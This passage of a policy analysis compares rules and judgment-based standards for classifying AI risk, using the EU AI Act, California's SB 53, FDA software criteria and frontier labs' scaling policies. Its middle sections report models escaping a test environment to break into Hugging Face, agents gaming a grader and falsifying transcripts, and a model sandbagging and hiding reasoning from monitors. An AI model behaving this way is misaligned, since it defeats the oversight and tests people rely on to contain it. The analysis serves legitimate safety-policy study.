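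Synthetic data makes training compute harder to count. If the developer in this example also spent 3 × 10²⁵ operations having a larger model write training text, the total under the EU's rules would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether the model would exceed California's threshold. Labs often train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation, and Nesov speculates that Anthropic may have done this for one of its Opus models. Most of the compute behind such a model's abilities may have gone into training the larger model.

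The mismatch will grow as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that newer methods are roughly three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now train a model of similar ability with about 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so after one further improvement it would no longer cover an equally capable model. These are one commenter's estimates, but any steady gain in efficiency will eventually have the same effect.

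backslashN draws a wider conclusion, that the disclosure is bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. If those still take very large training runs, a compute threshold would continue to catch the models that matter most.

The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. Only the legislature can make those changes, so SB 53's threshold could remain in force long after the agency has advised replacing it.

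Labs are also looking for a better measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each lab would commit not to pass a limit until it reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it avoids the problem with SB 53. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab that kept to a limit on loss alone could still make a model much better at hacking.

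### Four criteria for clinical software

US regulation of medical software shows that a list can change without anyone amending it. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines
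- it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software

This list is stricter in form than the EU's, which requires only one of four conditions. Like the EU's, it has no separate test of low risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, proposed in a 2019 draft to leave some low-risk software alone even if it failed the criteria, but dropped this from its final guidance in September 2022.

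In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the third criterion narrowly, taking Congress's word "recommendations" to mean a set of options. Software that suggested three suitable drugs could be exempt, but not software that named only one, gave a patient's risk score for a specific disease, or supported urgent decisions, as a sepsis alarm does. The FDA was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily, which may be worse when there is only one suggestion or little time to question it.

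The distinction fits badly when a patient has only one reasonable treatment. A developer would have had to either accept regulation as a device maker or add a second, inferior drug, which would have made the software less useful and perhaps less safe. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to say that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria.

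Congress didn't change the criteria in these years, but the FDA tightened the exemption and then loosened it by reinterpreting the criteria and deciding when to enforce the law. This was much faster than legislation, and because the guidance is public, developers and critics can compare the two versions. It also leaves developers less secure, because a promise not to enforce the law doesn't change the software's legal status, and a later administration can withdraw that promise.

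Congress had also given the FDA a formal way to tighten the exemption. The agency can issue an order bringing a particular kind of software back under regulation if it finds that the software's use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. An order is slower than new guidance but harder to overlook. The European Commission will have similar choices once providers start using its four conditions. It can amend the list or revise its guidelines, and revising the guidelines will be quicker.

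### When an update becomes a way out

In comparing rules and standards, Kaplow assumes that a rule lasts long enough to justify the work of drafting it. In the earlier example, the rule broke even with the standard after 100 cases. It would never break even if it had to be redrafted from scratch after every ten. Anthropic's research threshold had three wordings in under five months, while the company released only a few models. The condition on clinical software has applied to many products for a decade, so it is worth the trouble to reinterpret it occasionally.

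An open judgment needs no redrafting, but its standard can shift unnoticed. When Anthropic changed its research threshold, it had to publish the new text and log the difference, so readers could see whether the threshold had become stricter or looser. But the company could accept a weaker "strong argument" in 2028 than it would have accepted in 2026 without changing the policy's wording. Outsiders could notice only by comparing the arguments, and redactions in the public reports may hide the relevant part.

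Changing a company's list is far easier than changing a statute. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a new version, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company can therefore update the policy as the technology changes, but the policy is also a weak promise, because the people it is meant to restrain can propose changing it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

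Many of Anthropic's revisions still fixed flaws in its policy. When it gave up the sixfold buffer, for example, it replaced a margin it couldn't measure with more general requirements that addressed the same danger. The revision of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend, although Anthropic's reasoning about insiders may have been sound. Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it had to meet that standard.

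OpenAI handled the timing better in one respect. It judged Astra by the existing thresholds while its rewrite was pending, and did not redefine Critical when a model was close to that threshold. It was less careful about the safeguards, which it specified only two days before the release.

A lab could remove much of the suspicion by applying each looser condition only to models it has not yet begun to test, so that it chooses the rule before it knows which of its products would benefit. Anthropic has accepted a milder restraint for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. It has pledged to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it, but it has made no such pledge about its capability thresholds.

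## Which form lets more dangerous systems through?

No regulator or lab has published a false-negative rate for either form, so the question cannot be answered directly. But we can work out which form would do less harm at given error rates, and studies of the AI Act and of frontier models give some idea of what raises those rates.

### A worked comparison

The following figures are invented. Suppose that 1,000 systems could seek an exemption and 20 of them are dangerous. A cautiously drafted list exempts 10% of the dangerous systems and holds 40% of the harmless ones to the stricter duties. Developers who argue their own cases tend to judge their systems safe, so they exempt 30% of the dangerous systems and hold only 5% of the harmless ones to the stricter duties. A competent assessor with no stake in the result exempts 5% of the dangerous systems and holds 10% of the harmless ones to those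 duties.

| Form | Dangerous systems exempted (of 20) | Harmless systems burdened (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | 2 | 392 |
| Biased judgment | 6 | 49 |
| Unbiased judgment | 1 | 98 |

Compared with the biased judgment, the list prevents four false negatives and adds 343 false positives. It is the better choice if one false negative costs more than

(392 − 49) ÷ (6 − 2) ≈ 86

false positives.

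appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German startups, cites an estimate of what a false positive might cost under the AI Act. A company with 50 employees would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year to make one high-risk product comply. At those prices, the list is better if the average dangerous system that slips through does more than about €19 million to €27 million of harm. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects a few hundred applicants might do less harm than that.

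A frontier model could do more damage, but its safeguards also cost more. Suppose a disaster would cost $500 billion and one in ten wrongly exempted models would cause one. Each wrongly exempted model would then cost $50 billion on average, and the list is better if unnecessary safeguards cost less than about $580 million per model.

The break-even point also depends on how rare dangerous systems are. If 200 of the 1,000 systems were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, the list would be better once a false negative did more than seven times as much harm as a false positive. If only two were dangerous, the threshold would be about 873 times. A strict list is therefore hard to justify when nearly all products in a class are harmless, unless the rare failure is very bad.

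The unbiased judgment exempts fewer dangerous systems and burdens fewer harmless ones than the list does. Compared with the biased judgment, it burdens 49 more harmless systems but exempts five fewer dangerous ones, so it is better if a false negative is more than about ten times as bad as a false positive. On these figures, the case for a list depends on unbiased assessors being hard to find or hard to recognize. This is close to Schauer's argument for withholding power from people who are likely to overrate their own judgment.

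When the stakes are high, even a small bias in judgment is enough to make the list preferable. If one false negative does as much harm as 1,000 false positives, a judgment that burdens 5% of harmless systems has to miss fewer than about 12% of dangerous ones to do better than the list. But the error rates of both forms can change, because legislators can write looser lists and assessors can demand stronger evidence.

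### Errors that come together

The biased judgment in the example exempts six dangerous systems on average, but the average doesn't show how the errors are spread. Suppose 20 assessors each independently judge one dangerous system, with a 30% chance of missing the danger. The chance that all 20 systems get through is about 3 in 100 billion. Now suppose the assessors all rely on one test method, which has a 30% chance of being so flawed that it misses every dangerous system. The average is still six, but there is a 30% chance that all 20 systems get through and a 70% chance that none does.

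A gap in a list has the same effect. Suppose the list exempts two of the 20 dangerous systems because its drafters didn't think about search tools that hide some applicants from recruiters. If such tools become popular and make up 12 of the next 20 dangerous systems, all 12 will be exempt, even if every provider and official applies the list correctly. Developers can also read a public list and design products to fit the gap. A flaw in a test method is harder for them to exploit, but also harder for outsiders to notice.

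Software that helps companies apply a list can spread mistakes too. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes a tool that classified a system as prohibited whenever the user selected "real-time biometric identification". The tool didn't distinguish between use by the police and use by a private company, although the Act does. Every private company that selected that option would get the same unreliable answer. This mistake makes the law look stricter than it is, but one that made it look laxer would spread the same way.

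Clustered errors are easier to correct, because a single fix covers every system that fits the gap, while 20 unrelated mistakes need 20 fixes. Accepting clustered errors for this reason may make sense for hiring tools, whose harms regulators can usually stop once they notice them, but not where a single failure could be irreversible or where many failures at once would overwhelm the people who have to respond.

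### How reliably people apply a list

Most of the evidence on lists concerns the AI Act's high-risk uses. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, the German organisation appliedAI (2023) tried to classify more than 100 business systems under the drafts of the Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. It identified the unclear areas as critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

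These results don't show how well the four exemption conditions work, because appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* did not consider them in its 2023 analysis. It also reports that some classifications were unclear because the researchers knew too little about the system, so the wording of the law did not cause all of the doubt.

The appliedAI Institute's 2026 study used the final text of the Act. Five language models voted on how to classify each startup's products, based on public descriptions, and two people reviewed the results. They couldn't classify 69 of the 628 startups, or 11%. The overall high-risk share would be 23% if none of those were high-risk and 34% if all of them were, a much narrower range than in 2023. But the two studies used different samples and methods, so the final text is not necessarily that much clearer than the drafts.

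The models appeared to err on the side of caution. Judged by the reviewers' final answers, they missed none of the 142 high-risk startups and wrongly labelled 55 of the other 417 (13%) as high-risk. But the reviewers saw the models' labels before deciding, and a label became final if both reviewers accepted it. If the models labelled a high-risk startup as low-risk and both reviewers accepted that, the study would count the mistake as a correct answer. The count of misses also excludes the 69 unclear startups, which were probably the hardest to classify.

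In many of the difficult cases, the outcome depended on one missing fact. Software that plans shifts might be low-risk if it uses only predicted customer numbers, and high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. A tool that analyses batteries could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure. The provider would normally know these facts, so it should be able to classify its product more reliably than an outsider, but it also has more reason to want a particular answer.

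Providers' staff still find it difficult to classify AI systems. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), employees of a large international company did this with an online tool. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question of whether another EU law required an independent check of the product.

Schnitzer and colleagues also watched 11 employees use an earlier version. When considering the prohibited uses, several thought about how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often classified it wrongly as a result. This would tend to produce false positives. The study focused on where people struggled, so it doesn't give a rate of correct answers.

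*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports error rates for software that classified artificial scenarios. The software missed 12% of the high-risk scenarios. Of the scenarios it labelled high-risk, 18% belonged in another class. Real products are probably harder to classify because their descriptions are often incomplete or written to sell.

Legal experts disagree as well. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three experts scored how well the technical documents for an AI system complied with parts of the Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the worst case, one expert gave a credit-scoring system's documents a 1 for risk management and the other two gave them a 5. The experts were judging the quality of a system's safeguards rather than whether it fitted a listed use, so their disagreement is at least as worrying for open risk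 judgments as for lists.

No error rates exist for the four conditions themselves. Even a study of how often providers misapply them would miss some false negatives, because it would count the CV database that overlooks foreign degrees as a correct exemption. To find such cases, researchers would have to follow exempted systems and see whom they harmed. They can't do that for many systems until providers start relying on the conditions.

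### The work that OpenAI did not monitor

An open risk judgment can fail before anyone tests a model, when a developer decides which of its work needs a safeguard. OpenAI made such a decision when it concentrated its automated monitors on the work it judged riskiest rather than monitoring every run in which models used tools. The selected work could combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access.

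In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it. OpenAI said that Astra, the model for which it could not rule out the Critical level a few weeks later, "was not involved".

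OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had in effect exempted a dangerous system from a safeguard by leaving the tests unmonitored.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account of the break-in, based on six days that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators did not set out to confirm OpenAI's account, so we have only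 the company's word that the monitors were off, although the admission is easier to believe because it is embarrassing.

OpenAI's reasons for monitoring other work also applied to these tests. The models were capable and had tools, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The company had tested the isolated environment and probably trusted it to contain the models. If so, the case for going without monitoring depended on the isolation working, and when the isolation failed, no monitoring was in place to detect it.

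The failure also spread as correlated errors do, because the test environments all relied on the same service for installing software. Agents used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, so hundreds of agents could use a weakness that one had found. OpenAI concludes that companies need several overlapping but independent controls.

Monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. However, the company improved those monitors after studying this incident, specifically to detect the kinds of behaviour it had found, so the ones it had in July might have done worse.

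More alerts would have helped only if staff had acted on them. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the shared service to communicate and move through the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

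These were errors of judgment about evidence OpenAI already had. The company has since set a 30-minute deadline for severe alerts, which leaves less room for such errors.

A fixed rule to monitor every run with tools would have covered the hacking tests, whatever OpenAI thought of the model. The worked comparison suggests this rule would have been reasonable even without hindsight. A false positive would have meant using roughly 20% more computing power to monitor a harmless run. That is a small loss compared with a break-in, so OpenAI could have accepted many false positives.

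OpenAI's new rule doesn't go quite that far, because it leaves out models less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was comparable to Sol in scale, and OpenAI had underestimated it. If the company underestimated a future model in the same way, it could judge that model less capable than Sol and leave it unmonitored too.

### What tests of a model can miss

Arguments that a model is unable to do something dangerous depend on tests that draw out what it can do. Anthropic's 2024 review had already found that some tests left out basic techniques for this, and the Hugging Face break-in suggests two more reasons why a test might underestimate a model's abilities.

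Whether a test catches dangerous behavior can depend on how long it runs. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they became to probe their environment and join the other agents. It had also allowed some of them far more reasoning than its public products do. In a shorter test, the model might have stayed within its limits.

A test of one isolated agent can also miss what a group can do. Wijk and colleagues found that agents working together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A lab might correctly find that a single agent can't carry out an attack but wrongly conclude that a thousand agents can't either.

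Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Many agents had worked out the answers to their hacking tasks without doing the hacking, and OpenAI's scoring system did not check how they got them, so it could have credited the model with skills it had not used. The agents wrongly believed that the system did check. Much of the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been an attempt to learn how the scoring worked so that they could get around it.

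#### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports that the model sometimes reasons about how OpenAI will grade or monitor it. OpenAI distinguishes this from acting on that reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful. OpenAI can count either behaviour only when the model writes its reasoning down, so the true rate could be higher.

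Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded the warnings about its alignment tests, which look for harmful or unauthorised behaviour. It wrote that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also advised readers to consider the limits of its monitoring and the evidence that the model recognises tests. The warning is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much to discount a good result.

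#### Models that underperform on purpose

Models that do badly on purpose can also undermine inability arguments. When OpenAI told Astra to do this, it could do so largely undetected. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and took this to mean that the model may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

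These experiments measure what Astra can do under instruction. Estimating a false-negative rate would also require knowing how often it underperforms without being told to, which they don't measure.

Weaker monitoring also makes encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the older model had misbehaved 100 times and monitors had caught 80%, producing 80 flags. Astra could have received 40 flags because it misbehaved 50 times and monitors again caught 80%, or because it misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught only 40%. OpenAI attributes the drop to better behaviour, and its other tests support this, but the number of flags alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

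Even the records of a test may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two reports may describe different records. A safety case that relied on such transcripts would need to show that nobody, including the model, had altered them.

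#### Why a clean record proves little

No lab has published how often it wrongly finds a model to be below a capability threshold. A lab would learn of such a mistake only if later tests or an incident revealed it, and there have been few models to test. If a lab had cleared 20 models, and each finding had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there would still be a 12% chance that all 20 were right. A perfect record would therefore be only modest evidence that the lab's error rate was below 10%. In practice, the lab would know even less, because a dangerous model may do no visible harm for a long time.

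Authorities could learn much more about exemptions for hiring tools, because there will be many of them. If inspectors examined 300 exempt tools at random and found none dangerous, probably fewer than 1% of all exempt tools would be dangerous. If 1% were dangerous, inspectors who could recognise a dangerous tool would find at least one in a sample of that size about 95% of the time.

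## Can a framework combine a list with judgment, and who should check it?

In the worked comparison, a competent assessor with no stake in the result did better than either a closed list or a developer's own judgment. Such assessors are scarce, so it makes sense to save them for the cases where they matter most. Regulators have done this in at least four ways, using a list to decide most cases and judgment for the exceptions or for the list itself.

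### A list with an override for unusual danger

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. Each agency keeps a list of "categorical exclusions", kinds of project that normally have no significant effect, such as routine building repairs. A listed project needs no detailed study unless there are "extraordinary circumstances", such as an endangered species on the site, that could make its effects significant. In 2014, the US Government Accountability Office cited an estimate that exclusions made up about 95% of environmental reviews.

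The agency has to show that the project fits a listed category and that it looked for unusual dangers. If it finds none, an opponent has to persuade a court that the finding was unreasonable.

An override reduces the false negatives that come from gaps in a list. The only override in Article 6(3) of the AI Act is a fixed rule, the bar on profiling, so it doesn't cover the CV database that overlooks foreign degrees. With a broader override, an authority could accept that the database meets a condition and still hold it to the high-risk duties because it excludes a group of applicants.

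But an override only helps if someone uses it. In April 2009, the US agency in charge of offshore drilling approved BP's exploration plan for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico under a categorical exclusion. A year later the well blew out, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig and causing a huge oil spill. Officials could have treated a very deep well as an unusual danger, but they had approved many similar plans and handled this one as routine.

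### A presumption that the developer can rebut

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no such risk. The provider has the burden of proof. The Act doesn't suspend the stricter duties for such models while the Commission decides, and they stay in place if it finds the argument insufficient.

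Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations but outdated methods, and the model performs like the best models of three years earlier. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the company could use test results to show that its model is far behind. This is an inability argument, and the company could still choose its tests selectively, but it has to convince an outside authority. Under the US memo M-25-21, by contrast, the agency that wants to rebut the presumption also decides whether it has succeeded.

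Rebuttal reduces false positives. If the Commission designates a model that is below the threshold, it has to justify the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

### A shortcut inside an argument

Providers can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. The Code mostly requires arguments. For each risk, a provider has to assess its model, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and normally have independent evaluators test the model. The provider can skip the independent tests for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

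The provider must know the reference model well, and that model must either have been through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The new model qualifies if the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and no known change in its design or safeguards would increase the risk.

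The shortcut most obviously benefits a lab that releases a smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model. The lab has the burden of proof, but it makes the comparison itself. The shortcut reduces needless repetition, and requiring a fully assessed reference model should limit gradual drift. If a lab compared each model only with the one before, ten successive improvements of 3% would compound to 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). The comparison can still produce a false negative if the benchmarks don't measure what has changed. For example, two models might get the same scores in short tests although only one of them can work unsupervised for days.

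### A list whose entries expire

EU law restricts lead, mercury and other hazardous substances in electrical equipment, but lists exempt uses, such as those for which manufacturers have no reliable substitute. Most exemptions last no more than five years. To renew one, a manufacturer must apply at least 18 months before it expires and justify it again.

Setting an expiry date for exemption conditions reduces the false negatives that arise when technology makes a condition outdated. Under the AI Act, a condition stays in force until the Commission has evidence for deleting it, whereas if conditions expired, providers would have to produce evidence for keeping them.

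It matters whether an exemption continues or lapses when the decision to renew it is late. An exemption for a hazardous substance remains valid while the Commission considers an application to renew it. One for lead in certain solders was due to end in July 2021 but continued for more than four years after that because the Commission had not decided. Under US copyright law, exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks instead lapse every three years unless the Librarian of Congress renews them. In 2012 the Librarian let the exemption for unlocking new mobile phones lapse, and Congress had to restore it two years later. Letting an exemption lapse is the better default if a false negative could be catastrophic, but it would be harsh on a small company selling a harmless hiring tool.

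| Combination | Who has to show what | Failure it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| List with an override | The agency shows that a project fits the list; an opponent has to show that it wrongly ignored an unusual danger | False negatives from gaps in the list |
| Rebuttable presumption | The provider shows that its model poses no systemic risk | False positives from a crude trigger |
| Listed shortcut | The provider shows that its model is no riskier than an assessed one | Repeated work on similar models |
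| Expiring list | Whoever wants to keep an entry shows that it is still justified | False negatives from outdated conditions |

The invented figures from the worked comparison show why overrides and rebuttals suit different dangers. The closed list exempted 2 of the 20 dangerous systems and 588 of the 980 harmless ones. If an official with an override caught half of the exempted dangerous systems and wrongly revoked the exemption for 5% of the exempted harmless ones, the override would prevent one false negative and add about 29 false positives.

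Now suppose that developers can instead rebut the list's result before an independent assessor. The assessor frees half of the 392 harmless systems that the list had burdened, but also 5% of the 18 dangerous ones. On average, this removes 196 false positives and adds 0.9 false negatives. If a false negative does as much harm as 100 false positives, both the override and this rebuttal are worth having. If it does as much harm as 1,000, the override is still worthwhile but the rebuttal is not, because it adds harm equivalent to 900 false positives and removes only 196.

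### Starting with principles and moving towards rules

A framework can also change its mix of rules and judgment over time. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first require frontier developers to follow broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure. Regulators would closely oversee how developers apply these principles, and would urgently build their own expertise. As regulators learned which practices work, they would probably replace some principles with specific rules, such as a set procedure for testing dangerous capabilities.

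The proposal assumes that people understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. A detailed rule written under those conditions could soon be outdated or encourage companies to tick boxes. Close oversight matters because principles alone would leave each lab to decide what "safe" means.

The objection is that regulators may never learn enough to write the rules. If they need to see 20 models before they can specify a good test, and the test stays useful for only five, they will always be behind. Anthropic's move from specified tests to open arguments between 2023 and 2026 gives the objection some support. The company still hopes its recommendations for the industry will become "increasingly specific over time", but says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

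The objection is weaker for safeguards than for capability tests. Regulators could make rules for safeguards early, like OpenAI's ban on internet access during training, and leave the question of whether a model is dangerous to judgment for much longer.

### Four possible judges

All of these designs need someone to decide whether an unusual danger exists or an argument is good enough.

| Judge | Advantage | Weakness |
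|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the system best and can act at once | Gains from the exemption |
| A reviewer the developer selects | Brings an outside view and may see private evidence | Depends on the developer for access and often for money |
| A licensed evaluator | Has to meet public standards and can lose its licence | May still compete for the developer's business |
| A regulator | Has no client to lose and can have the power to refuse | Often has less expertise and may face political pressure |

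A developer can separate some of these roles internally. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's Code requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance about that management. This makes it harder for a problem to arise that no one is responsible for, although everyone in these roles works for the same company.

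Licensing in AI is still mostly a proposal. In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed two bills that California's legislature had passed (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would create registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally, with common standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

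### What outside reviewers have found at Anthropic

The best record so far comes from reviewers that a developer selected. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. If it wrongly finds that a model is below the threshold for automated AI research, that mistake also removes the requirement for external review.

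The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. In GovAI's analysis of the policy, Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic would effectively be "grading its own homework".

When the policy does require a review, Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval. Reviewers need expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities and can't have a financial interest in the company. They shouldn't be organisations that depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. They receive a nearly unredacted report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report. Anthropic says it will work towards completing external reviews before the board sees a report.

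METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments and mostly agreed with the conclusions, though not always with the reasoning. In October 2025, it reviewed a pilot report and found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). In March 2026, it agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). However, it found several supporting claims weak and pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. It was also unconvinced by the staff survey on automated research, though it accepted the conclusion (METR, 2026).

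A sharper disagreement between a developer and an outside reviewer came in November. METR, which had access to private evidence, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

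These reviews have exposed weak arguments that the public could not have found alone. They provide less evidence about whether outside judges can stop a dangerous release, because METR agreed each time that the risk was low and had no power to block anything. For Opus 4.6, METR also based its agreement partly on evidence from after the release.

Reviewers' access has improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review of the August report's misalignment section only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Under the newer terms, METR can disclose whether Anthropic has redacted its findings and whether its conclusions depend on the redacted material.

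### Anthropic's draft law

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers and their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and labs could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

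Under the bill Hashim describes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators.

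This puts the burden of proof on the government, so a model would stay on the market when the evidence was unclear. The doubt that led OpenAI to restrict work on Astra would probably not have been enough to block the model under this bill. The court would also have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode points out that the bill doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

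Hashim's other main criticism is that evaluators would need no licence and the department could never set standards for them or for safe models. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in July, includes standards for evaluators. Anthropic's version would also override some state laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. The bill would therefore rule out the approach that Schuett and colleagues recommend, in which a regulator learns from early cases and writes more specific rules.

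A reasonable argument for involving a court is that a government that could block models on suspicion might use that power to punish a company it disliked. Hashim attributes the bill's design partly to Anthropic's bad experiences with the executive branch. But a law could guard against this abuse without requiring proof of imminent catastrophe at the start. For example, it could let a regulator delay a release for a few weeks on weaker evidence and require a court's approval for a longer delay.

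Anthropic has said it will revise the bill's wording on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, its chief executive proposed an outline for legislation that includes auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI progress (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

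OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model.

One measure it suggests for the thresholds is perplexity, which is calculated from a model's average loss L when predicting text:

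perplexity = eᴸ.

A perplexity of 7 means that, on average, predicting the next piece of text is as hard for the model as choosing among seven equally likely options. Lower scores are better, so a model would reach a threshold when its perplexity fell to a set level. Labs' scores would be comparable only if they used the same text and units. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside perplexity.

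The proposal sensibly combines the two forms: it would use a number to determine when a lab has to make its case, and then judgment to determine whether the case is good enough. Because all labs would face the same threshold, a lab that stopped there would have less reason to fear that a careless rival would overtake it. This addresses the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

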